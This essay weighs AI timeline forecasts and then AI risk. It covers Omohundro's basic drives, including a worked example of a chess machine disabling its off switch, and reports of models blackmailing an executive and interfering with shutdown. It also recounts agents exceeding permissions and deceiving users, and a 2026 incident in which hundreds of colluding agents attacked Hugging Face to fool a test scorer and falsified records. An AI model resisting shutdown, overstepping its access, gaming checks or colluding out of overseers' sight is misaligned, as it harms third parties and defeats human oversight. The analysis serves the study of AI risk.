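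Some readers thought that Kurzweil had predicted the right events too early, and that many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. A constant ten-year delay would move his human-level machine from 2029 to 2039. If everything instead takes twice as long as he expected, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the machine will arrive in 2059. The drop in his score between 2009 and 2019 fits the second pattern better, since a constant delay should hurt ten-year and twenty-year predictions about equally. A commenter on Armstrong's results also noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. Lanier and Holland had expected software to lag instead.

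Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The judgement about his self-assessment is well supported. Judging his forecasting requires a comparison, and nobody has found another forecaster who published a similar list in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, but one of his readers asked what the chance rate was. It has no clear value when some predictions are daring and others are about local roads.

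### Brooks marks his own work

Brooks marks each prediction accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic when the year he named arrives. In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted but only with hidden human help. His main example is the driverless taxi. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some cars blocked junctions.

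The category describes Waymo fairly, since its cars still need people. But it applies only to cases that would otherwise count as Brooks being too pessimistic, so it can only improve his score. He judged his prediction about the conversational program more strictly. At the start of 2024 he gave himself half credit, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns but remembered only the current conversation. In January 2026 he withdrew the half credit and wrote, "I was too optimistic." He may have been too hard on himself, since by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, though not in the way a person remembers a friend.

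In the same scorecard, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming, and answered "No and yes." He had not named them, but he had given the right date and said that the key paper already existed. *Attention Is All You Need*, in which Google researchers introduced the design behind language models, had indeed been published in June 2017. Brooks admitted that he was lucky with the year.

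He also interpreted the wording generously. He had predicted something "beyond deep learning", but language models are deep learning on a larger scale, as he explains elsewhere in the scorecard. A stricter marker might call the prediction wrong so far. The dates also fit poorly with his current view that a new idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, since only five and a half years passed between that paper and ChatGPT. He could reply that the underlying neural networks were decades old, but then the rule depends on which idea one counts from.

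On 26 July 2026 Brooks retired his long tables and marked seven more predictions before they were due. Six of them said that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028:

- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities
- a city closing a sizeable area to human drivers
- electric cars reaching 30 per cent of American car sales
- a robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help
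- a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door
- regular flights into orbit for paying customers

He marked all six correct. The seventh prediction, that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, failed. Brooks first describes both of his early spaceflight predictions as correct, but later concedes that he was too optimistic about this one. The six correct predictions were all lower bounds on when something would happen, which slow progress can only confirm, and the failed one was the only upper bound.

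Brooks's lower bounds carried some risk in 2018, when companies were promising much earlier dates. He recalls that some people took great offence at his figure for electric cars. Those cars had less than 8.5 per cent of the American market in 2025. He also made his taxi prediction more likely to fail by agreeing to count services with remote human helpers. Nineteen of his predictions remain, and none is due before 2030.

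A scorecard covers only what its author chose to predict. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his list and 582 times eight years later. He admits he did not foresee this increase, but it doesn't lower his score because he had made no prediction about it. His AI list likewise included nothing about writing software or proving theorems, where machines have since improved very quickly.

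### Patterns in ninety-five forecasts

Few forecasters publish scorecards, so Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in the forecasts themselves. In 2012 they took a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, picked out the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecast gave a range.

Some people suspected that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had named this the Maes-Garreau law, and Brooks's remark that Kurzweil would die on schedule despite his wishes plays on the same idea. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law therefore does not describe the group, though it may describe a few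 individuals.

Another suspicion, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, held up better. Of the 62 forecasts they labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Brooks cited this finding, among others, in 2014 as proof that people just guess.

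That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for who was an expert. The authors had misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date. One of its entries, "expert authority", covered experts who gave no reason beyond their intuition and also outsiders who relied on experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, landed among the experts, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

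| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Even so, forecasts seem to depend a good deal on who makes them. People who work on AGI are the most optimistic, probably in part because few people who think it is a century away would make a career of it. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, maintained that AI experts are still poor forecasters of AI. They disagree widely, many of their past dates have failed, and research on expertise suggests that skill in forecasting AI is hard to acquire. Forecasters of AGI wait decades to learn whether they were right, so they get almost no practice.

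The clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to publish a date than someone who expects it in two hundred. Forecasts of "twenty years" will also keep failing until one is right, and nobody can tell from the earlier failures which one that will be. Kurzweil has kept the same date while it went from thirty years away to three, so he does not fit the pattern.

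### Whether the hardware came, and what it brought

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed breaking a prediction into parts before judging it, and used Kurzweil's book as one of five test cases. In the earlier study, Armstrong and Sotala had separated forecasts that depend on steady work from those that depend on new ideas. Engineers can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up. A forecast based on computing power is therefore sound only if its author can show that no new idea is needed. Moravec and Kurzweil both thought that most of the progress would come from cheaper computing.

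The first part of their forecast can now be checked. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at $999, nearly the price both men had used. By Nvidia's specifications, it does about 56 trillion ordinary calculations a second. It can also do about 1,800 trillion a second of the low-precision, four-bit calculations that some neural networks can use, if it can skip half of them.

| Target for $1,000 | On ordinary calculations | On four-bit calculations |
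|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 100 trillion a second | 56% of the target | 18 times the target |
| Kurzweil, 20,000 trillion a second | 0.3% of the target | 9% of the target |

The comparison is inexact because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, Kurzweil counted the simple operations of a neural network, and the chip's two figures differ thirtyfold. The card's price also excludes the rest of the computer it needs. Allowing for these differences, Moravec's date of about 2030 looks reasonable, and Kurzweil's 2023 was too early. On the count most favorable to Kurzweil, the card fell short by a factor of eleven. At his own recent rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the price will reach his target at the end of 2029.

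Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought that a brain holds a megabyte for every million instructions it performs per second, or 100 terabytes at his estimate of the brain's speed. The card has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that. Brooks notes that the largest language models occupy more than a terabyte and are too big for phones or the cheap chips inside robots.

The hardware did bring a good deal of intelligence, though not on the machines Moravec had in mind. Language models improved enormously as companies gave them more computing, as he would have expected, but they did so in data centres, at a training cost that Brooks puts in the billions of dollars. Fluent conversation therefore arrived before a $1,000 machine could match the brain's computing power. Moravec had argued that no owner would tie up an expensive machine to imitate one person, but he did not allow for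 an owner who trains a model once and then sells its services to millions of people.

The same forecast was too early for robots. The household robot with a lizard-level mind that Moravec predicted is sixteen years overdue, although the computing he thought it needed has been cheap for most of that time. Robots' difficulty with handling objects may turn out to be the sort of gap that he said would count against his view. He could reply that his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, but then his hardware date would be wrong too.

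### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the kind of test that Turing had described. A judge spent five minutes texting with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was which. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of human character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Turing had expected judges to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time by about 2000. The judges facing GPT-4.5 were right only 27 per cent of the time, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. However, five minutes is a short conversation, and the result depends on the researchers having told the model to pretend to be human.

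A more useful measure of progress is the length of the tasks a machine can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and estimates of the more recent doubling time range from three to four months.

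If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 170 hours in a little over a year. Brooks's iPod example is a good reason to be careful with such extrapolations. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, and in March it corrected an error that had inflated recent figures by up to a fifth. The horizon is also based on succeeding only half the time, which would be too unreliable for most jobs, and real jobs seldom come with instructions as clear as a test's.

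The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to be easy for people and hard for machines. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1 per cent. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard supporting software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Still, a rise from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is very hard to reconcile with the idea that machines only repeat what they have seen. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that some of what people call a model's intelligence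 lies in the software around it.

The developers' own figures are the most directly relevant to Good's feedback loop. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic made those ratings using its own models, which it sells. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose what to study, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to step in.

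Outside researchers have less to report. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the case separates building an experiment from knowing whether it has answered the question, two abilities that the developers' percentages combine.

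AI systems have also been unreliable. Brooks once asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program for a new Apple chip, and it gave him detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist. He accepts that specialised coding assistants have improved a great deal since then, but he has seen much less progress in robot hands. Over eight years, suction grippers became far better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while jointed robot hands barely improved. Humanoid robots perform dances they have practised on hard, flat floors, but in live demonstrations a person usually controls the robot's hands remotely. Brooks knows of no robot that comes close to a nine-year-old's ability to carry a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase and work out how to open a drop box they haven't seen before.

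The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, and their dates for AGI are later than the test scores might suggest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's standard for AGI is high, requiring a machine to be better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, so they thought AGI only about 40 per cent likely by 2050. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

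Progress on computer work over the past two years has been closer to what Kurzweil expected than to what Brooks expected. In 2017 Brooks thought human-level machines were well over a century away, and little in METR's figures suggests that machines will take that long to match people at computer work. Brooks has been right about manual work for decades. Forecasters should now give 2029 a serious chance if they define human level by desk work, but they have much less reason to if they include manual work such as plumbing.

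### What would settle the 2029 question

The wager with Kapor has the clearest test. Under Kurzweil's published rules, he can call for a session at any time if he raises the money, though the Long Now Foundation need not run more than two before the final one in 2029. Each session has at least three trials, each with its own 24 hours of interviews. The rules do not specify how many trials the computer has to pass, and the committee would do well to decide that before it knows the results.

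Forecasters on Metaculus do not quite agree about the outcome of the wager. On Barnett's question about it, they gave the machine an 85 per cent chance of winning. In September 2025, a smaller group forecast when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed and hostile judges, and their median date was April 2029. That implies a nearly even chance of missing the wager's deadline on what sounds like much the same test. The two questions are worded differently and were answered by different people, but 85 per cent looks too confident.

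A pass would show that a machine can convince suspicious people it is human through two hours of text conversation, which is much more than Jones and Bergen tested. It would not confirm Kurzweil's broader claim that AI will do everything any human can do. To test the intellectual part of that claim, independent examiners would have to choose tasks from many occupations that the developers have not seen, give them to both machines and professionals, and count every time a person helped the machine.

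The physical part can be tested with tasks already on Brooks's list. By the end of 2029, a robot should be able to climb out of a van with a parcel and leave it inside the door of a house it has never seen, and to help a frail person out of bed safely. If no robot can do these things by then, the broad claim is false, regardless of who wins the $20,000.

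## How dangerous: whether a capable machine would act against people

Whether machines that surpass people will do harm is a separate question from when they will arrive. Nobody has a superintelligent machine to study, but weaker systems now provide some evidence, and two of the arguments for staying calm are specific enough to test. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own, which he thought were centuries away. Kurzweil argued that people would merge with their machines and so have no rival to fear, and Brooks made a similar argument in 2008.

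### Whether harm requires intention

In a 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks responded to a story he knew from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer decides that it knows better than its makers and starts killing them. He argued that to turn on people successfully, a machine would need volition, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools that could beat theirs. Combining existing systems would not be enough, because nobody knew how to connect the knowledge in IBM's question-answering program Watson to what a Roomba senses. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Brooks thought they had made little progress on it in decades.

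The philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil in 1998 that robots could not be conscious. In a later review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine would need real malice to set out to destroy people, and that only a conscious being can have real malice. In his view, computers have no beliefs or desires, so they will never rise up by themselves. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill.

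The institute that Yudkowsky had helped to found, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to both men in 2015. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* argued that they had addressed a different worry from Bostrom's. He was concerned about a machine that is very good at planning and predicting results but pursues a badly specified goal. Such a machine need not feel anything about people. An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being conscious. Faulty trading software needed no ill will to lose the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, when it made millions of trades in 45 minutes.

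MIRI also quoted a reply by Stuart Russell, who put the problem more mathematically. If a machine's actions affect n things in the world but the score it maximises depends on only k of them, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values, because it can give up any amount of them for a slightly higher score. In Wiener's bottle factory, the score depended on the number of bottles but not on the money tied up in unsold ones.

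A machine can therefore cause harm without intending to, but Brooks's argument is still partly right. Knight Capital's software did nothing to keep itself running, and the losses ended within the hour. To do lasting damage while people are trying to stop it, a machine has to anticipate their actions and counter them. For that, it needs something like the understanding of people and the superior tools that Brooks described. It also needs a reason to resist, which a badly specified goal does not obviously provide.

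Brooks had assumed that anyone worried about AI must think it was close, but MIRI pointed out that Bostrom thought other experts' dates were too early. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Bostrom thought the chance that such machines would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than these figures implied. He wanted to start work on safety early because a safe machine would probably take longer to build than an unsafe one. For example, if an AGI is 200 years away and a safe AGI is 250 years away, an unsafe machine could be built 50 years before a safe one.

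Brooks had cited a study by Kaj Sotala to show that forecasters just guess. Sotala found it curious that Brooks was then so confident himself. MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who had seen many attempts at powered flight fail. That person had good reason to doubt the next attempt, but no good reason to say that flight was centuries away.

These are good reasons not to dismiss the problem, but they do not show how much work was worth doing in 2015. Researchers preparing for a machine two centuries away might well study the wrong kind of machine. At the time, Yoshua Bengio gave much the same reason for ignoring the subject.

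### Why a chess machine might resist its owner

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already proposed a reason why machines might resist. He spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit and published the argument the next year in "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008). He opens the paper by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answers that it would unless its designers were very careful.

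Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, began with the faults that a machine might find in its own preferences:

1. Imagine a machine that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive round in circles for ever, using up time and energy without gaining anything by its own standards.
2. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own program has a reason to remove such faults, including ones that have not yet cost it anything. Evolution removes only the faults that animals actually run into. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month.
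3. Economists have proved that an agent with no faults of this kind behaves as if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, more matter, energy, space and time will help. Being switched off will not.

Omohundro concluded that almost any goal gives a machine four "drives", which are to use resources efficiently, keep operating, acquire more resources, and find new ways of achieving the goal. He thought the last might even lead machines to music and poetry. The drive to acquire resources was behind most of the frightening scenarios. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he added that a machine will usually protect its goals from being changed, since a future version with different goals would work against the present ones.

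An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. A chess machine's utility is the number of games it will win. It has time for 1,000 more games and wins nine out of ten, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. It has three options:

- It does nothing. The expected number of wins is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 450.
- It gives up 10 games to disable the switch, which cuts the chance of a shutdown to 5 per cent. The expected number is 0.95 × 0.9 × 990, or about 846.
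- It gives up another 10 games to take over a second computer, which raises its success rate to 95 per cent. The expected number is 0.95 × 0.95 × 980, or about 884.

The third option is best, although nobody programmed the machine to value its survival or other people's computers.

Omohundro accepted that designers could override a drive by giving the machine an explicit conflicting goal. In this example, they might subtract 500 wins from the score for touching the switch, which would make doing nothing the best option again. But that penalty is too small if the machine expects to play 2,000 games. Doing nothing is then worth 900 wins, while disabling the switch is worth about 1,701, or about 1,201 after the penalty, so the machine still disables it. Omohundro also warned that a sufficiently intelligent machine would treat any such barrier as a problem to work around, perhaps by building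 another machine to do what it could not.

Real chess programs do none of this. A chess program picks the best move in the current position, and its calculation doesn't include its owner, its plug or future games. Omohundro's argument requires a machine with a goal that depends on what happens later, a model of the world that includes the machine itself, and some way to affect whether it stays on. He thought that self-improvement would turn almost any powerful system into such a machine. But nothing in a program that only picks chess moves would lead it to improve itself, so his argument works best for machines that already have long-term goals.

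Commercial demand is a better reason to expect such machines. Customers will pay for an agent that finishes long tasks, and such an agent has to keep track of its own situation and deal with obstacles. It may still lack a single fixed goal. A reader called Roko raised this possibility with Yudkowsky in 2008, when he said that his own mind did not work like a tidy optimiser.

Some critics have treated Omohundro's argument as a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have", as Responsible Intelligent Systems put it in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a sceptical post on a Utrecht University blog. Omohundro told his 2008 audience that the argument covered every design they had discussed that day, but only in "sufficiently powerful" versions. The fact that ordinary chess programs don't resist their owners therefore doesn't refute him, though it leaves him without an example.

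Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try not to be turned off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this, yet some adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him. The logic is right, but the adults may have doubted that anyone would build a machine that meets these conditions.

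### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several laboratory tests produced the behaviour that Omohundro had predicted. Anthropic reported that models from several companies, acting as an assistant in a fictional firm, sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a shutdown procedure, in some cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

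The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use. The experimenters invented dramatic situations, and the models, which had learned from many stories about rebellious computers, may have been continuing one. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside four large developers, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

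METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside such tests in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

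METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. The four companies gave METR access to private information, but any of them could have left the study without the public hearing about it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. The report may therefore omit some of what went wrong.

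In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident larger than any METR had known about. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity problems, many of which could not be solved in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

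The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. They could already produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them, and they were trying to learn how to fool it. Cotra (2026) admitted in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had expected to find them stealing the answers.

An AI system sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though the investigators had little time to check its work. It found that 97 cited an interest in the scorer, 66 cited obtaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure, and 21 cited helping other agents. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join. A third dropped a plan to email a stranger for access to data because this would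 be social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Scans of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

This is strong evidence that a machine can do harm without intending to. Agents with no apparent hostility attacked another company because they expected the attack to help them pass a test. They also did this without hands or bodies. Brooks had allowed for tools other than hands, but he expected the necessary tools and understanding to take centuries. The attack required far more understanding of software than of people.

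The attack differs from Wiener's examples, in which a machine does exactly what its owner asks. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended method, and they understood this, so the mistake was not in the instructions. Training had probably rewarded something closer to a high score than to honest work, but the investigators did not examine it and could not confirm this.

The agents' behaviour only partly fits the drives Omohundro described. The agents sought access and computing resources that nobody had told them to acquire. But some risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Many of these had already lost any chance of passing, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Shutdown could not make that agent's outcome worse, just as it could not for a chess machine that had no way left to win. Other agents helped when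 they had nothing to gain. This may be because OpenAI had trained the agents to work with others in certain cases, as Wijk and colleagues mention. The agents' behaviour does not look like the pursuit of a single fixed goal, with survival as a means to it.

The agents also did not protect themselves from being switched off. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Switching agents off still worked even with hundreds of them cooperating, although nobody seems to have done it to stop the attack.

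The agents tried to hide what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of the agents' actions, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. This distinction matters for judging the agents' goals but matters less for safety, because people would read the same records.

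The investigators could not establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI did not let the investigators question that model. They had only six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent, to read the transcripts. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage the work, but he expects such sabotage to become a real worry.

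Ajeya Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from the cheating known six months earlier. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which might then recruit more capable models and gradually gain control of the company. Her estimate of what agents could do is plausible, given how quickly their abilities have improved. The 50% figure is harder to defend, because it implies that cheating and takeover differ only in degree. To attempt a takeover, agents that wanted to pass a test would have to acquire much longer-lasting aims, or find that their existing aims required lasting control.

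A reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. This explanation is close to Omohundro's argument and requires no wish to rebel. But it is not very reassuring, because it implies that harder tasks and more capable agents could lead to worse behaviour even if the agents' goals stayed the same.

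### Whether merging would come in time

Kurzweil predicts that the first machines will reach human level by 2029 and that people will start merging with machines in the 2030s. The state of brain implants suggests that merging will take longer. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant in a person in January 2024. By September 2025 it reported that 12 people with severe paralysis had one and used it to control computers by thought. University groups have implanted electrodes in dozens of other people over the past two decades, mostly for similar purposes. Even if Neuralink's total has grown tenfold since 2025, its medical trial is still small.

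These devices also transmit information slowly. Neuralink's first user reached about 8 bits a second when moving a cursor. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, about 40 per cent of the speed of ordinary conversation. If conversation carries 39 bits a second, the figure Bengio used, that is about 15 bits a second. This is a remarkable improvement for her, but a healthy person can already communicate faster with a computer by talking to it.

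Kurzweil's forecast depends on far larger connections between brains and computers. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, so reaching a million would take ten doublings. Getting there between 2024 and 2035 would require a doubling about every year. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, ten doublings would take 70 years. Even a million electrodes would reach only a tiny share of the billions of neurons in the cortex.

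Advanced AI may well speed up the necessary surgery and engineering, as Kurzweil could answer. But people would then depend on a machine more capable than themselves to build their protection against such machines, which is safe only if that machine already does what people want. I. J. Good faced the same difficulty when he hoped that a docile machine would explain how to keep it under control.

Merging would not necessarily remove the conflict, even if the implants arrived in time. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a person's mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The artificial part would then do most of the planning, and engineers would still have to align its goals with the person's. Mistakes might be harder to notice inside somebody's head, because people can reject a chatbot's advice but might not be able to distinguish an implant's suggestion from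 their own idea.

A slower merger would be safer, with the biological brain in control at every stage and enough time to correct mistakes. But it would protect people only if AI outside their heads did not advance much faster in the meantime. Merging therefore protects people best if somebody also slows AI down, but in 2023 Kurzweil declined to support even a temporary pause. Merging would also leave out anyone who could not afford an implant or did not want one.

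### What divides the experts

Experts give very different figures for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun has put his below 1 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that nobody has a standard method for calculating the figure. Each estimate, and any average of them, therefore reflects personal judgements about matters such as timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

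In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked instead about the beliefs behind such judgements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. All the respondents had graduate-level training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning, and about two thirds were academics. The table gives the share who agreed with each of several statements from the survey.

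| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |

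The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who thought of AI as a tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. Others thought of advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own, and they wanted developers to be more cautious. The first group shared much of the outlook of Brooks's 2014 essay "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat".

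Field also found that the people who were least worried knew least about AI safety research. He asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", a later name for Omohundro's idea that many different goals lead to the same subgoals. The term was unknown to 63 per cent of them or known only by name, while 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it. (His abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match his results.) He suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, not because they have considered and rejected them.

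The survey gives that only modest support, though it may be true of some people. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each answer accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation, so many who did not know Omohundro's idea by name had evidently come across it or thought of it themselves.

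The sample makes the comparison between professions even less certain. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of it, or no more than ten people, and the average scores Field reports for them are consistent with a group of seven. Most came from a fellowship programme he was taking part in. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. He published the results in February 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave both groups reason to reconsider their views.

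Field tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four texts: an extract from Russell on alignment, Joy's *Wired* essay, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.
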